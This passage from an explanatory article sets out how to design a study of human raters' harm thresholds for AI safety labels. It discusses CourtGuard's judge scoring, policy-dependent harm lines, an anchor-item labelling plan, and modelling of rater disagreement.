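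The scoring system around a policy can also contain a threshold. In *CourtGuard* (2026), Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues have one AI agent argue that a response breaks the supplied policy and another defend it. A judge then gives 1 to 3 points for how badly the response breaks the rules and 1 to 3 for its practical threat. A total of 5 or 6 is unsafe, and 4 is borderline. A response with the lowest threat score can therefore be rated borderline at most, however badly it breaks the rules. The team has to decide how to treat borderline verdicts before it can say that the policy alone sets the line.

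Most policy changes also do more than shift a threshold. Suleymanov and colleagues give the example of a health company that wants to allow general wellness advice but refuse diagnoses. Compared with a filter that refuses all serious medical questions, this policy is more lenient on wellness advice and equally strict on diagnoses. If a new policy allows some responses that previously counted as unsafe and bans some that counted as safe, no single shift along the old harm scale can explain the change.

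### A design for collecting pairs and labels

*PKU-SafeRLHF* is a useful starting point because Ji and colleagues collected safety labels, three levels of severity and comparisons from the same pool of responses. They combined human and AI annotation, which made the labels more consistent. A team that wants to measure raters' thresholds should collect their labels before showing them an AI's suggestions, which could pull them towards the same threshold.

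Suppose a team has 30 raters and 600 responses covering six kinds of harm. It could choose 60 responses as anchor items, ten for each kind of harm, ranging from harmless to severe. Five raters could label each of the other 540. The tasks below are in the order raters would do them.

| Task | Judgments per rater | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Compare pairs of anchors, with ties allowed | 60 | Whether raters share an ordering |
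| Label all anchors by personal view | 60 | Each rater's threshold |
| Label other responses by personal view | 90 | Harm across the full set |
| Label some borderline anchors again a few weeks later | 20 | Rating noise |
| Learn the policy, then label all anchors by it | 60 | How far instructions move each threshold |

This comes to 290 judgments per rater and 8,700 in total. All raters should compare the same 60 pairs. About half the pairs should combine different kinds of harm, because comparisons within one kind can't show how raters weigh it against another. Raters should finish the comparisons before seeing any labels, and nobody should force their rankings to match their labels. The repeated labels must come before the policy training, or a change of standard caused by the training would look like noise.

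Any two raters would share at least 60 labelled responses, compared with an average of about two in HateXplain. Sixty responses are enough to estimate a rater's overall threshold to within about a third of a point, if raters are as noisy as in the earlier examples. Ten anchors for one kind of harm would leave an error of at least 0.63 points, so the team should use the estimates for each kind of harm to compare groups of raters instead of individuals.

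For the policy labels, raters should also record which rule they applied, so that the team can find the affected labels if a rule changes. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends keeping this link between rules and examples, which most projects lose. Each label should include the rater's identity, the date and the policy version.

The team can look for the causes of disagreement by modelling each rater's labels, as Oesterling and colleagues do. One of their models gives each rater a weight for every harmful concept in a text, such as ammunition, and a constant that makes "safe" the default answer. Two raters with similar weights but different constants probably differ in threshold, while raters with different weights are probably responding to different harms. The models predicted the labels of AI raters with more than 80% accuracy, so the team can use them as a guide to where to look,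 but not as a replacement for the comparisons.

If the raters share an ordering, the team choosing the line can concentrate on the responses that only some raters flag. In our example, those are responses 2 to 7, and reading them would show what each line allows better than comparing percentages would. If the team later moved the line from response 3 to response 5, only the labels of responses 3 and 4 would change. If the raters order some harms differently, then before counting any votes the team should settle how those harms compare or set a separate line for each.
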